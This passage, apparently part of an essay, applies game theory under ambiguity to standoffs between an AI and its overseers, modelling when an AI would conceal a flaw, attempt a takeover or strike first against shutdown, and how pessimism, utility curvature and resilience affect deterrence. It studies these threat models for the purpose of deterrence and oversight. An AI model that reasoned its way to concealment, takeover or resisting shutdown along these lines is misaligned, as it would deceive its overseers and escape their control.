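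Sophie Bade reached a similar result in 2011 for a broad class of preferences. In her model, as Eichberger and Kelsey recount, two-player equilibria are observationally equivalent to Nash equilibria. One of her assumptions excludes players, such as the AI in the reporting game, who give an event weight when it would bring a bad outcome but none when it would bring a good one. Her other key assumption is that both players see the same amount of ambiguity in a move, so the AI would find its own choice as ambiguous as the overseers do. Dow and Werlang, like Eichberger and Kelsey, instead assume that players know what they themselves will do.

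*Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* makes a different criticism, that the use of supports is ad hoc, and defines belief by choices instead. If changing the payoffs attached to an opponent's move would never alter the player's choices, the player believes that the opponent will avoid that move. An AI that believed, in this sense, that its overseers would not delete it could not be deterred by the possibility of deletion. The paper builds a version of rationalizability on this definition, and silence in the reporting game fails its test too.

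The choice between these notions depends partly on what one wants to model. Lo wants ambiguity to be the only departure from Nash equilibrium, so he keeps the assumption that players understand each other's reasoning. Dow and Werlang allow a player to doubt that understanding. Their notion seems more realistic for an AI and overseers who have never faced each other before, but it also lets the theory fit more outcomes.

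### Hedging with a coin

Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, lets players randomise, whereas Dow and Werlang's players choose a single move. Each player has a set of probability distributions over what the others will do and chooses the randomised strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff. In equilibrium, each player's set must contain the strategy the others actually use. The result is Nash equilibrium if every set contains a single distribution, and everybody plays maxmin if every set contains all distributions.

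Randomising is attractive under ambiguity because it can serve as a hedge. Klibanoff takes the idea from Howard Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg. If you do not know whether an urn contains more red or more black balls, you can flip a coin to choose which colour to bet on, which gives you a one-half chance of winning whatever is in the urn.

Lo gives an example in which a player thinks the opponent will choose "right" with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The player's first move has a payoff of −2 against "left" and 0 against "right", and its second has a payoff of 1 against "left" and −1 against "right". Each move has an expected payoff of −0.8 in the worst case, but a coin flip between them has an expected payoff of −0.5 whatever the opponent does. The same beliefs can therefore form an equilibrium in Dow and Werlang's theory, where the player is indifferent between the two moves, but not in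 Lo's, where it prefers the coin flip.

Lo traces the difference to the order in which players think they move. Tossing a coin removes ambiguity if the opponent's choice is already fixed when the coin lands, just as it does when the ball has already been drawn from the urn. If the player thinks it moves first, the coin only determines which ambiguous gamble it will face. Lo finds no compelling reason for either view. In a standoff, an AI might well think that its overseers settled their shutdown policy long ago, and then tossing a coin would help it. Overseers who expect the AI to respond to whatever they do would not benefit from tossing one. Eichberger and Kelsey also regard the role of randomising as unresolved, and the players in their model do not randomise.

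### More than two players, and optimism

Eichberger and Kelsey (1994) extended Dow and Werlang's definition to any finite number of players in *Non-additive beliefs and game theory*, and published an article on the extension in 2000. They concentrated on the wholly pessimistic neo-additive case and called 1 − δ the degree of confidence. Every equilibrium consists of maxmin play when confidence is low enough, but when it is high enough, players behave as in some Nash equilibrium, provided they think their opponents act independently and agree in what they expect of each other. The confidence required for this depends on the payoffs. In the reporting game, the AI will report only if its confidence is at least 99%.

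With three or more players, equilibrium no longer requires the players' beliefs to agree. An AI facing a company and a government might expect the government to intervene, while the company expects the government to stand aside. The AI might also think the company and the government will act together because both read the same incident report.

The number of players can matter a great deal. Eichberger and Kelsey describe communities that share an environment whose quality depends on the lowest effort any of them makes. Low effort gives a community a guaranteed payoff of 1, while high effort gives it 2 if all the others make a high effort too and 0 otherwise. A community that expects high effort from the others, but with only confidence c in each, values high effort at 2 × cⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of communities. At 90% confidence, high effort is worthwhile with seven communities but not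 with eight.

A shutdown that works only if every data centre operator takes part has the same structure. If there are enough operators, they may not cooperate even if they expect each other to. But this result assumes that doubts about individual operators multiply. If each operator instead had 90% confidence in the others as a group, high effort would be worth 1.8 regardless of the number of operators.

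Optimism causes a different problem. A neo-additive capacity with any optimism gives positive capacity to every move, so the supports described above contain everything the opponent could do. If an AI predicts repair, with δ = 0.02 and α = 0.5, its capacity is 0.99 for repair and 0.01 for deletion. The 0.01 reflects a general tendency to hope for the best outcome, whatever that is, rather than an expectation of deletion.

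In *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (2014), Eichberger and Kelsey define the support of a neo-additive capacity as the support of π, the player's prediction. An equilibrium under ambiguity is then a set of beliefs in which each player's support is non-empty and contains only best responses of the other players. They defend the definition by the weights a player uses to value its options. A move in the support of π gets some weight whatever the payoffs are, while any other move gets weight only when it brings the best or the worst outcome.

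That defence works only if the overseers have at least three possible moves. If they can only repair or delete, each move always brings either the best or the worst outcome, so the AI gives both moves weight whatever it predicts. The weights of 0.99 on repair and 0.01 on deletion add up to one, so this AI would choose exactly as an AI with no ambiguity that put a 1% probability on deletion. Yet under the definition, the first AI's support contains only repair, while the second's contains both moves. In a standoff with two moves, the modeller therefore has to stipulate the support, because it can't be inferred from the players' choices.

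The 2014 paper also needed a new existence proof, because the usual fixed-point theorems do not work once players may be optimistic. Eichberger and Kelsey prove that if a game meets two conditions, it has an equilibrium in which each player expects a single move from every other player. Stating these conditions requires ranking each player's moves from low to high.

- Positive externalities: each player is better off when the others choose higher moves.
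- Increasing differences: a higher move becomes more attractive when the others choose higher moves.

In the standoff, restraint is the higher move. The first condition holds if each side would rather face restraint than a strike, whatever it does. The second holds if the preemptive incentive W − S is at least as large as the predatory incentive F − P. Assurance games always satisfy the second condition. Games of chicken never do, and Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma does not either, because its predatory incentive is larger.

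Those standoffs may still have an equilibrium, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conditions also cover a much wider range of beliefs than neo-additive ones. For neo-additive beliefs with fixed δ and α, there is a simpler way to show that an equilibrium exists.

Radul (2026), in *Equilibrium for Max-Plus Payoff*, proves that Dow–Werlang equilibria exist in games where the moves can form a continuum and players score their options using maxima and sums instead of averages. A continuum of moves would suit standoffs in which a strike can be anything from a small restriction to total war, but nobody has applied the result to one.

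### Finding equilibria

Eichberger and colleagues give a method for finding equilibria in games with neo-additive beliefs. They construct a new game in which each player's payoff from a combination of moves is the neo-additive value of its own move, with the opponent's move in that combination as the prediction π. Any pure Nash equilibrium of the new game, meaning one without randomising, is an equilibrium under ambiguity of the original game.

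The recipe works because the worst and best payoffs of a move do not depend on the prediction. They act as a fixed penalty or bonus on the move, which leaves an ordinary game. Like every finite game, this one has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, and its probabilities can serve as the players' predictions. Eichberger and Kelsey used this argument in 1994 to prove that an equilibrium exists for pessimistic players with any degree of confidence above zero. The argument also covers optimistic players, because the bonus for the best case is fixed too.

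In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in thousands, striking yields 1 at worst and 5 at best, while restraint yields 0 at worst and 3 at best. h denotes δ(1 − α), the extra weight on the best case. The new payoffs are the same for both sides.

| Player's own move | Player predicts restraint | Player predicts a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 5 − 4w | 1 + 4h |
| Restrain | 3 − 3w | 3h |

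If a player expects restraint, striking is better by 2 − w, which is at least 1 because w is at most 1. If the player expects a strike, striking is better by 1 + h. Striking is therefore strictly dominant, so both sides strike whatever the values of δ and α.

Anyone who hopes uncertainty about human reactions will restrain an AI must first show that the AI's payoffs are not those of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game more uncertainty would not help, but changing the payoffs can, as Salib and Goldstein propose to do with legal rights. This argument does not carry over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because what happens in the first round can affect the second.

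### Where dominance stops short

Three nearby cases look similar and come out differently.

In the first case, a coin flip between two moves dominates a third, though neither of the two does so alone. Suppose an AI gets 10 from striking if its overseers are slow and 0 if they are quick. Restraint gives it 0 if they are slow and 10 if they are quick, and stalling gives it 4 either way. A coin flip between striking and restraint is worth 5 on average whatever the overseers do, so an AI that maximises expected utility would never stall. An AI with a capacity of 0.3 for each response values striking and restraint at 3 each, less than the 4 from stalling, so it stalls.

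*Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* gives a general test. A move can be a best response to some capacity unless a single move or a mixture beats it in an enlarged game, where the opponent may choose sets of moves and the player gets the worst payoff in the set. In that game, stalling passes the test because the coin flip is worth 0 against the set containing both responses, since striking and restraint each have a worst payoff of 0. If the AI can hedge with a coin in Klibanoff's way, stalling fails because the coin flip is then worth 5.

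A strike may only weakly dominate restraint, meaning that it is sometimes better and never worse. Eichberger and Kelsey showed in 1994 that if a player's moves all have different worst payoffs, any lack of confidence removes weakly dominated moves from equilibrium. Saklakov ruled out peace in the borderline case, Δ = 0, because an indifferent AI might attack anyway. Ambiguity gives a firmer reason to rule it out when the AI's preemptive incentive is positive and its worst case is an attack by the overseers. If the AI expects restraint, striking is then better by w(W − S), so even the slightest pessimism makes it prefer to strike.

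The remaining case involves ambiguity about the world as well as about the opponent. Lo adds a third player, nature, to a modified prisoner's dilemma. His example could be applied to a standoff in which some technical fact, unknown to both sides, favours either the AI or its overseers in a fight. A lone attacker gets 6 if the fact favours it and 1 if it does not, and its victim gets 0. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack.

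Suppose both sides think the probability that the fact favours the AI could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and each judges an attack by its worst case. The AI's worst case is a probability of 0.3, which makes a lone attack worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5. The overseers' worst case is a probability of 0.7, which makes a lone attack worth 2.5 to them too. Both prefer the 3 they get from peace, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

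If the two sides shared a single probability, peace would be impossible. The AI would attack restrained overseers if it thought its chance was above 0.4, and the overseers would attack a restrained AI if they thought the AI's chance was below 0.6. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, and mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. Under ambiguity, each side can fear that the fact favours the other, and this can keep both from attacking. Lo's near-equivalence with Nash equilibrium therefore does not extend to games in which the players are also unsure of the payoffs.

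This is consistent with the result for Salib and Goldstein's game, where striking is better whatever the opponent does. Striking no longer dominates once the description of the game includes the unknown fact, because a lone attack is worse than peace if that fact favours the other side.

### The objection to free parameters

Lo's main objection to Dow and Werlang's equilibrium is that it requires very little of the players. He shows that two rational players who are completely ignorant of each other always satisfy it. They don't need to know whether the opponent is rational or what the opponent believes. When a player is completely ignorant, any single move can be the support of their beliefs, so one can always pick a support that is a best response. Every game also has a continuum of equilibria, at least one for each degree of uncertainty, and the structure of the game doesn't determine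 which degree applies. A modeller can therefore explain either outcome by choosing the degree of uncertainty, high if an AI backs down and low if it attacks.

The players also reason oddly. The AI in the reporting game believes that its overseers will repair it and knows that deleting it would be against their interests, yet the thought of deletion still determines what it does.

Eichberger and Kelsey reply that moves outside the support are ones that the player considers unlikely but cannot rule out. The player may doubt that its opponents are rational or that it has understood the game correctly. Rothe, in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Normal Form Games*, bases his equilibrium concept on the first doubt. He argues that a player whose opponent may not be rational faces genuine uncertainty, which non-additive beliefs capture best. The AI's payoffs in the table assume that overseers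 choose policies in their own interest, but an AI could reasonably give some weight to panic, error or political pressure without being able to say how much.

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper defend the same behaviour with a business example. A firm considers entering a monopolist's market. If the monopolist accommodates the newcomer, each firm earns d, and if the monopolist starts a price war, each loses L. The newcomer earns nothing by staying out. If it expects accommodation with confidence c and puts the remaining weight on the worst case, a price war, it stays out when c is at most L/(d + L). When L is three times d, the newcomer needs more than 75% confidence to enter.

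In the Nash equilibrium where the monopolist accommodates, the newcomer enters however large the possible loss L is, as long as both amounts are positive. Eichberger and colleagues find it more plausible that the size of the loss should matter. They also suspect that firms' confidence would grow as they watched how the monopolist behaved, which could be tested. An AI and its overseers may have few chances to observe each other before the standoff that matters most.

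These arguments give players a good reason to react to moves they do not expect, but they do not determine δ or α, which the theory takes as given. Eichberger and Kelsey treat the attitude to ambiguity as a personal characteristic, much as economists treat a taste for risk. Fixing δ and α in advance removes most of the excess equilibria, but the analyst still needs a basis for choosing their values, because small differences can change the outcome. With α = 1, the AI in the reporting game reports the flaw if δ is 0.5% and conceals it if δ is 2%, and no one knows how to measure such a difference in an AI.

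*Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* avoids the problem by not fixing these numbers. It identifies the moves that are best responses to some capacity consistent with what players know about each other's rationality. This makes the prediction weaker, because the result is a list of possible moves, and assuming ambiguity aversion makes the list longer. In an assurance game or a game of chicken, the list contains both striking and restraint.

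## When pessimism leads to restraint

The market-entry game of Eichberger and colleagues, which the last section used to defend giving weight to unexpected moves, is also the simplest case in which ambiguity leads to restraint. The table lists both firms' payoffs, with the entrant's first. Each firm earns d if they share the market and loses L in a price war. The incumbent's monopoly profit, M, is larger than d.

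| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | d, d | −L, −L |
| Entrant stays out | 0, M | 0, M |

Without ambiguity or randomising, the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In the other, the entrant stays out because it expects the incumbent to respond to entry with a price war. The incumbent loses nothing by planning this response because the war never happens.

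Game theorists usually reject the second equilibrium because it isn't subgame perfect, meaning that a player's plan isn't the best choice at every point where the player might have to carry it out. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent earns d by accommodating and loses L by fighting, so it would not carry out its threat to fight.

Under ambiguity, the entrant can also stay out even though it expects the incumbent to give way. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since an entrant that was sure of accommodation would gain d by entering. Refinements like subgame perfection exclude it because they only choose among Nash equilibria. But it is an equilibrium under ambiguity if the entrant's capacity for accommodation is at most L/(d + L), the limit given earlier for a wholly pessimistic firm. For an entrant with some optimism too, entering is worth (1 − w)d − wL, because accommodation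 is both the response it expects and the best possible one. It therefore stays out when w is at least d/(d + L).

Pessimism makes the incumbent give up its threat to fight. If the incumbent expects the entrant to stay out, planning to accommodate is worth (1 − w)M + wd and planning to fight is worth (1 − w)M − wL. Accommodation is better by w(d + L), which is positive for any w above zero, so even the slightest doubt that the entrant will stay out makes the incumbent prefer not to commit to a price war.

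Trembling-hand perfection, a refinement that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, eliminates the threat in a similar way, by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. But Selten let the probability of a mistake shrink to zero, so the entrant has nothing to fear and enters. Ambiguity need not shrink, so it can remove the threat and still keep the entrant out.

### Deterring a takeover attempt

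Now suppose an AI takes the place of the entrant. It gets a utility of 1 from a successful takeover, 0 from a failed one and 0.6 from complying with its overseers. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 if the overseers do not resist and 0.3 if they do. The overseers act only in response to an attempt, so complying gives the AI 0.6 for certain.

If the AI were sure that nobody would resist, it would make the attempt, since 0.9 is more than 0.6. If it expects no resistance but doesn't fully trust that prediction, the attempt is worth

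(1 − w) × 0.9 + w × 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.6w,

and the AI complies when w is at least 0.5. It is then deterred by a response that it does not expect and that the overseers may not intend to make.

A weight of 0.5 requires a lot of pessimism. Since w = δα, even a wholly pessimistic AI would need δ to be at least 0.5, and one with α = 0.8 would need at least 0.625. Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, cite Kilka and Weber's estimates from people's choices about financial markets. The average δ was 0.52, and people resolved about half of that ambiguity pessimistically, which gives a w of 0.26. Even the highest δ they found, combined with the highest pessimistic share, gives a w of only about 0.37, so a person with those attitudes would still attempt the takeover.

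The same 0.26 is more than enough in other games. Eichberger and Kelsey discuss an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which one player could take a safe payoff of 30 or choose among three risky moves. The best payoffs from the risky moves were 50, 45 and 40, and the worst were -250, -100 and -250. No Nash equilibrium includes the safe move, but about two-thirds of the players in that role chose it. A w of about 0.103 makes the safe move best whatever the player predicts, because the risky moves could gain little over the safe payoff compared with what they could lose. The threshold is higher in the takeover example because, compared with complying, the AI would gain as much from an unresisted attempt as it would lose from a resisted one.

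### How the value of compliance changes the threshold

The threshold depends on how much the AI values what it gets by complying. Suppose compliance gives it 36% of the resources that a takeover would. If its utility is the square root of its share, compliance is worth the 0.6 assumed above. If its utility is proportional to its share, compliance is worth 0.36, and the AI holds back only if w is at least 0.9.

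The square root is a concave function, so each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. A more concave utility function raises the value of a moderate share relative to having everything, so the agent needs less pessimism to choose restraint.

| Utility from a share x | Value of compliance | Lowest w at which the AI complies |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| square root of x | 0.60 | 0.50 |
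| cube root of x | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| fourth root of x | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| tenth root of x | 0.90 | 0 |

An AI with the fourth-root utility would comply if its w were the human average of 0.26. With the tenth-root utility, it would comply even without pessimism, because it prefers a guaranteed 36% of everything to a 90% chance of getting it all.

Concave utility produces aversion to known risks, which is different from aversion to ambiguity. Eichberger and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the same person can dislike known risks and seek out ambiguous ones. Evidence that an AI is cautious about gambles with known odds would therefore lower its overseers' estimate of the threshold, but they could not infer from it whether the AI's w exceeds that threshold.

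The value of compliance can also fall. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI systems outside human control, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that an AI that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks. If that prospect reduces the value of compliance from 0.6 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. If the value of compliance falls below 0.3, even a wholly pessimistic AI would attempt a takeover, because a resisted takeover would be better for it than compliance.

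### An optimistic AI

Ambiguity has the opposite effect if the AI expects resistance but gives extra weight, h = δ(1 − α) as before, to the best case, in which the overseers don't resist. The attempt is worth 0.3 + 0.6h, so the AI goes ahead when h is above 0.5, even though it expects the overseers to resist and would probably fail if they did.

The table compares an AI without ambiguity to two with δ = 0.7, a pessimistic one (α = 0.8) and an optimistic one (α = 0.2). Each number is the value of an attempt, and the AI complies if it is below 0.6.

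| AI's prediction | No ambiguity | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers do not resist | 0.90, attempts | 0.56, complies | 0.82, attempts |
| Overseers resist | 0.30, complies | 0.38, complies | 0.64, attempts |

Making the overseers' response more ambiguous can therefore help only if the AI would otherwise expect no resistance and is pessimistic enough. If the AI already expects resistance, it complies anyway, and adding ambiguity can only make things worse. Overseers with a response they are willing to use would do better to make that clear than to leave it ambiguous.

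### Threats that the overseers would rather not carry out

Gruetzemacher gives a reason why overseers might not use their strongest measures against a takeover, which makes it less strange to assume that they would not resist one. The last resort in his framework is to shut down critical infrastructure, including power, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. He argues that the threat of such measures deters an AI only if it is credible, and that governments may be unlikely to carry it out unless society can withstand the damage.

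Suppose the overseers would lose 100 from a takeover and 70 from a blackout. If they do not respond to an attempt, they expect to lose 0.9 × 100 = 90. If they respond with a blackout, they expect to lose 0.3 × 100 + 70 = 100. They would rather not respond, so their threat of a blackout is empty. Slight pessimism about whether the AI will comply gives them a reason to drop the threat, just as it does for the incumbent in the entry game.

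Now suppose that food reserves and backup power reduce the loss from a blackout to 40. The overseers' total loss from responding is then 70, compared with 90 from doing nothing. The same slight pessimism now gives them a reason to keep the plan ready. In this example, resilience changes what the AI should expect, so it deters even an AI that faces no ambiguity.

Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience deters an AI by making a takeover harder to plan and its results more uncertain. This uncertainty is a less dependable deterrent than a lower chance of success, which discourages any AI. Ambiguity about the overseers' response discourages only an AI that is pessimistic enough, and an optimistic one might see it as an opportunity.

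Some evidence suggests that the government's response would be hard to predict. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. An AI that could not tell whom the government would blame could have a high δ, though it might also try to get someone else blamed.

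However, many participants thought current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as the scenario assumed. If resistance reduced the AI's chance of success to only 0.5 instead of 0.3, the threshold in the takeover example would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If the chance stayed above 0.6 even with resistance, the AI would attempt a takeover whatever it believed about the response. Four runs of an exercise are weak evidence of what a real government would do, but they suggest that a response could be both unpredictable and weak, in which case its unpredictability would deter very little.

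### Mutual restraint in chicken

So far, the overseers have acted only after an attempt. In the game of chicken, they can also strike first, and each side wants to do the opposite of the other.

A player that expects restraint values its own restraint at P − w(P − S) and a strike at F − w(F − W). Restraint is at least as good when the weighted loss from a clash, w(S − W), is as large as the weighted gain from exploiting a peaceful opponent, (1 − w)(F − P). This gives

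w ≥ (F − P) / ((F − P) + (S − W)).

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium under ambiguity if each side meets this condition with its own payoffs. The same formula gives the earlier thresholds: for the entrant, F − P = d and S − W = L, and for the AI considering a takeover, both differences are 0.3.

With F = 5, P = 3, S = 1 and W = 0 for both sides, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. Without ambiguity, mutual restraint could not be an equilibrium, because each side would gain 2 by breaking it. If w is at least two-thirds for both sides, each holds back because it fears a strike by the other, even though it does not expect one.

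Two-thirds is also the probability with which each side strikes in the randomised Nash equilibrium of this game. If both sides randomised this way, they would both hold back only one time in nine and clash four times in nine, and each would get 5/3 on average. Two sufficiently pessimistic players each give a weight of at least two-thirds to being struck, but neither ever strikes, so each gets 3.

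If a player expects a strike, it strikes back when h is above (S − W)/((F − P) + (S − W)), which is one-third here. The two thresholds always add up to one, so a large gain from exploiting a peaceful opponent makes restraint harder to achieve and recklessness easier. Kilka and Weber's highest estimate for the optimistic weight, 0.34, would be just enough for recklessness in this example, but their estimates for the pessimistic weight are far too low for restraint.

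A player with w above two-thirds always holds back, and one with h above one-third always strikes. No player can be above both thresholds, because w and h add up to δ, which is at most one. A player above neither threshold strikes if it expects the other side to hold back, and holds back if it expects a strike. If neither player randomises, the equilibria are as follows.

| | Overseers' w above 2/3 | Overseers above neither threshold | Overseers' h above 1/3 |
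|---|---|---|---|
| AI's w above 2/3 | both restrain | only the overseers strike | only the overseers strike |
| AI above neither threshold | only the AI strikes | one side strikes, either one | only the overseers strike |
| AI's h above 1/3 | only the AI strikes | only the AI strikes | both strike |

Pessimism doesn't change the equilibria here until it reaches a threshold. Raising both sides' w from 0 to 0.6 leaves the same two equilibria, and one side strikes in each. Changing the payoffs may be easier than creating enough pessimism to reach the threshold. The AI's threshold falls to one-half either if the overseers promise to store it after a defeat, which raises its S from 1 to 2, or if better security reduces its F from 5 to 4.

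This kind of peace requires both sides to have chicken payoffs, and overseers are unlikely to have them. The most plausible exception is the case that worries Gruetzemacher, in which an AI is so embedded in critical infrastructure that fighting it means cutting off power and food. Overseers might then consider a lost fight worse than giving in. In an assurance game, where each side would rather fight back than give in, pessimism makes peace less likely.

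### Pessimism on one side

If only the overseers are pessimistic enough that their w is above two-thirds, they hold back but the AI still strikes. The AI gets 5 and the overseers get 1. If only the AI is that pessimistic, it holds back, the overseers strike, and the payoffs are reversed.

The effect is similar when players can choose how hard to push. Eichberger and colleagues study two firms choosing how much to produce. More output from one firm lowers the price for both, so each does best to produce less when the other produces more. A pessimistic firm worries that its rival will produce a lot, so it cuts its own output. If both are pessimistic, they produce less and earn more, without any agreement. Eichberger and colleagues suggest this may explain markets that look collusive although nobody can find evidence of collusion.

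The profits in the table come from their model, in which the price is one minus total output, with the cost per unit set at 0.25. They are scaled so that each firm earns 100 without ambiguity. A pessimistic firm here has δ = 3/7 and no optimism.

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm pessimistic | 100 | 100 |
| Both firms pessimistic | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Only firm 1 pessimistic | 62.5 | 156.25 |

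At this level of ambiguity, two pessimistic firms produce exactly as much as a cartel would. But if only one of them is pessimistic, its rival produces more in response, and the pessimist ends up much worse off than if it had trusted its prediction.

It is tempting to think that cautious overseers are safer overseers. In chicken, whether this is true depends on the AI they face:

- A very pessimistic AI, with w above two-thirds, holds back anyway. Overseers who also hold back get 3, but they would have got 5 by striking.
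- An AI above neither threshold strikes if it expects the overseers to hold back. Very pessimistic overseers therefore get 1, while less pessimistic ones might have got 5.
- An optimistic AI, with h above one-third, strikes whatever it expects. Very pessimistic overseers get 1, but so do overseers who simply predict the strike and give way.

In all of these cases, the overseers would do at least as well with correct predictions and no pessimism. The best argument for pessimism is that predictions can be wrong. Restraint guarantees the overseers at least 1, while a strike could leave them with 0. This is an advantage if a clash would itself be a catastrophe, but 1 is the payoff from being disempowered. Cautious overseers are safer for an outsider who only wants to avoid a clash, but if the outsider also wants humans to remain in control, they are safer only when the AI is very pessimistic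 too.

The overseers in this game would rather have a pessimistic AI than be pessimistic themselves. If the AI always holds back, they get a payoff of at least 3. It might be possible to train an AI to be this pessimistic, but the overseers would need to know that its payoffs were those of chicken. In an assurance game, the same training could make the AI more likely to strike.

Schipper (2020), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*, studies which attitudes to ambiguity do well in competition. One of his examples is a bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of a pie and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. A pessimist fears a large demand from the opponent and asks for little, so a less pessimistic opponent can ask for more. An extreme optimist demands everything, so either the optimist gets the whole pie or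 both get nothing, and the opponent can never do better than the optimist.

Schipper proves a similar result for a class of symmetric games in which aggression becomes less attractive to one player as the other plays more aggressively. In these games, some combination of optimism and complete disregard for what the opponent will do is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no player with different preferences can earn more than those who have it. Disregard works as a commitment because a player who ignores the opponent cannot be persuaded or frightened into giving way. In games where players want to match each other, he finds that, under some further conditions, extreme pessimism is stable instead.

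In the chicken example, as in the bargaining game, a player that always strikes never does worse than its opponent. It gets 5 and the opponent gets 1 if the opponent holds back, and both get 0 if the opponent strikes too. But this only measures success relative to the opponent, and two players that always strike destroy everything they were competing for. Overseers have little reason to care about doing no worse than the AI if both sides lose.

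They could still try to gain some of the advantage of commitment by letting someone less pessimistic make the decision. Eichberger and colleagues find that the owner of a firm in their output game can profit from hiring a manager more optimistic than the owner. The manager produces more, and the rival produces less because it anticipates this. With the right manager, the firm's profit is an eighth higher than it would be without ambiguity, provided the rival faces no ambiguity.

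In the standoff, overseers could delegate the shutdown decision to a bold official or an automatic system. An AI above neither threshold would then expect a strike and hold back. This works only if the AI learns about the arrangement and believes it. If the AI still expects hesitation, or is optimistic enough to strike anyway, delegation leads to a clash instead of a takeover. An automatic system can also react to a false alarm. For this reason, Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for the most drastic shutdowns, though he allows exceptions when people may have lost the ability to act.

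Making a shutdown less damaging is another way to keep overseers from giving in, but it also makes them more likely to strike first. If it raises their W from 0 to 0.9, the w at which they would hold back against an AI they expect to be peaceful rises from two-thirds to about 0.95. Once W is above S, they would rather fight than submit, and the game is no longer chicken for them. A less damaging shutdown probably raises F as well, because shutting down an AI that was doing no harm also does less damage.

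## When pessimism leads to a first strike

In an assurance game, W is above S and P is above F, so the fear of a strike works against restraint.

Take a player that expects the other side to hold back but gives the worst case, a strike, an extra weight of w. Its own restraint is worth (1 − w)P + wS, and a strike is worth (1 − w)F + wW. Restraint is at least as good if the weighted gain from keeping the peace, (1 − w)(P − F), is as large as the weighted protection that a strike offers, w(W − S). This gives

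w ≤ (P − F) / ((P − F) + (W − S)).

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium under ambiguity if each side meets this condition with its own payoffs. Here w has to stay below a threshold to keep the peace, whereas in chicken it had to be above a threshold.

With P = 6, F = 5, W = 1 and S = 0, the limit on w is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A player with w = 0.4 values restraint at 3.6 and a strike at 3.4, so it holds back. At w = 0.6 the values are 2.4 and 2.6, so it strikes even though it expects its opponent to leave it alone. Fear can also cause first strikes between players who use ordinary probabilities, as in a model by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel.

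### One pessimist is enough

Suppose the AI has w = 0.6 and the overseers have no ambiguity. The AI strikes no matter what it predicts the overseers will do. The overseers can work this out, so they strike too, which gives them 1 instead of 0. Mutual striking is therefore the only equilibrium, and each side gets 1 instead of the 6 it would get from peace. The overseers strike only because they know the AI's fear of them will lead it to strike.

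In chicken, pessimism hurts the pessimistic player and helps its opponent, but in an assurance game it hurts both players. Overseers in an assurance game therefore have no reason to want a pessimistic AI.

By contrast, an optimistic player that expects a strike still holds back if the extra weight it gives the best case, h, is above (W − S)/((P − F) + (W − S)), which is also 0.5 here. As in chicken, the two thresholds add up to one. If one side's h is above its threshold and the other side's w is below its own, the conflict equilibrium disappears. The optimist always holds back, and the other side holds back too because it expects this. But if the other side's w is above its threshold, it strikes anyway, and the optimist gets 0.

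When neither side has passed either threshold, peace and mutual striking are both equilibria, just as they are without ambiguity.

### An AI that compliance does not protect

In the last section's takeover example, the overseers acted only after an attempt, so compliance guaranteed the AI a payoff of 0.6. Now suppose they might shut it down even if it complies, which would give it nothing. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 if the overseers are holding back and 0.3 if they are already moving to shut the AI down. The AI's payoffs are P = 0.6, F = 0.5, W = 0.3 and S = 0, and its limit is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25.

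If this AI were sure that its overseers would leave it running, it would comply. With w = 0.3, it values compliance at 0.42 and an attempt at 0.44, so it makes the attempt. The human average for w, 0.26, is slightly over the limit for compliance. An AI with average human attitudes would therefore be too fearful to comply here, though in the earlier example it was too confident for pessimism to restrain it.

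The difference arises because compliance no longer guarantees 0.6. If it did, more pessimism could only make an attempt less attractive. For a player that expects restraint, pessimism lowers the value of each action in proportion to how much its payoff would fall if the opponent struck. That fall is P − S for restraint and F − W for a strike, so pessimism makes the action with the smaller fall relatively more attractive.

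| Example | Fall for restraint (P − S) | Fall for a strike (F − W) | Pessimism favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover attempt, compliance guaranteed | 0 | 0.6 | restraint |
| Chicken (P = 3, F = 5, W = 0, S = 1) | 2 | 5 | restraint |
| Prisoner's dilemma of Salib and Goldstein | 3000 | 4000 | restraint, but never by enough |
| Assurance game (P = 6, F = 5, W = 1, S = 0) | 6 | 4 | striking |
| AI that may face shutdown anyway | 0.6 | 0.2 | striking |

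A strike can therefore be the cautious choice, and it may well be for the overseers. If they wrongly hold back, they could lose control permanently, whereas if they shut the agent down unnecessarily, they lose a useful system. Pessimism will usually make them more inclined to shut it down, unless doing so could itself start a very destructive fight.

### The peace-making game

Eichberger and colleagues apply their theory to peace processes such as those in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. In their game, two parties each choose an effort between 0 and 1, written s₁ and s₂. Effort costs each party c per unit, for instance because extremists in its own camp threaten its leaders. Both parties receive the same benefit:

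- ε(s₁ + s₂)² if at least one of them stops short of full effort, where ε is between 0 and 1/4
- 1 if both make full effort.

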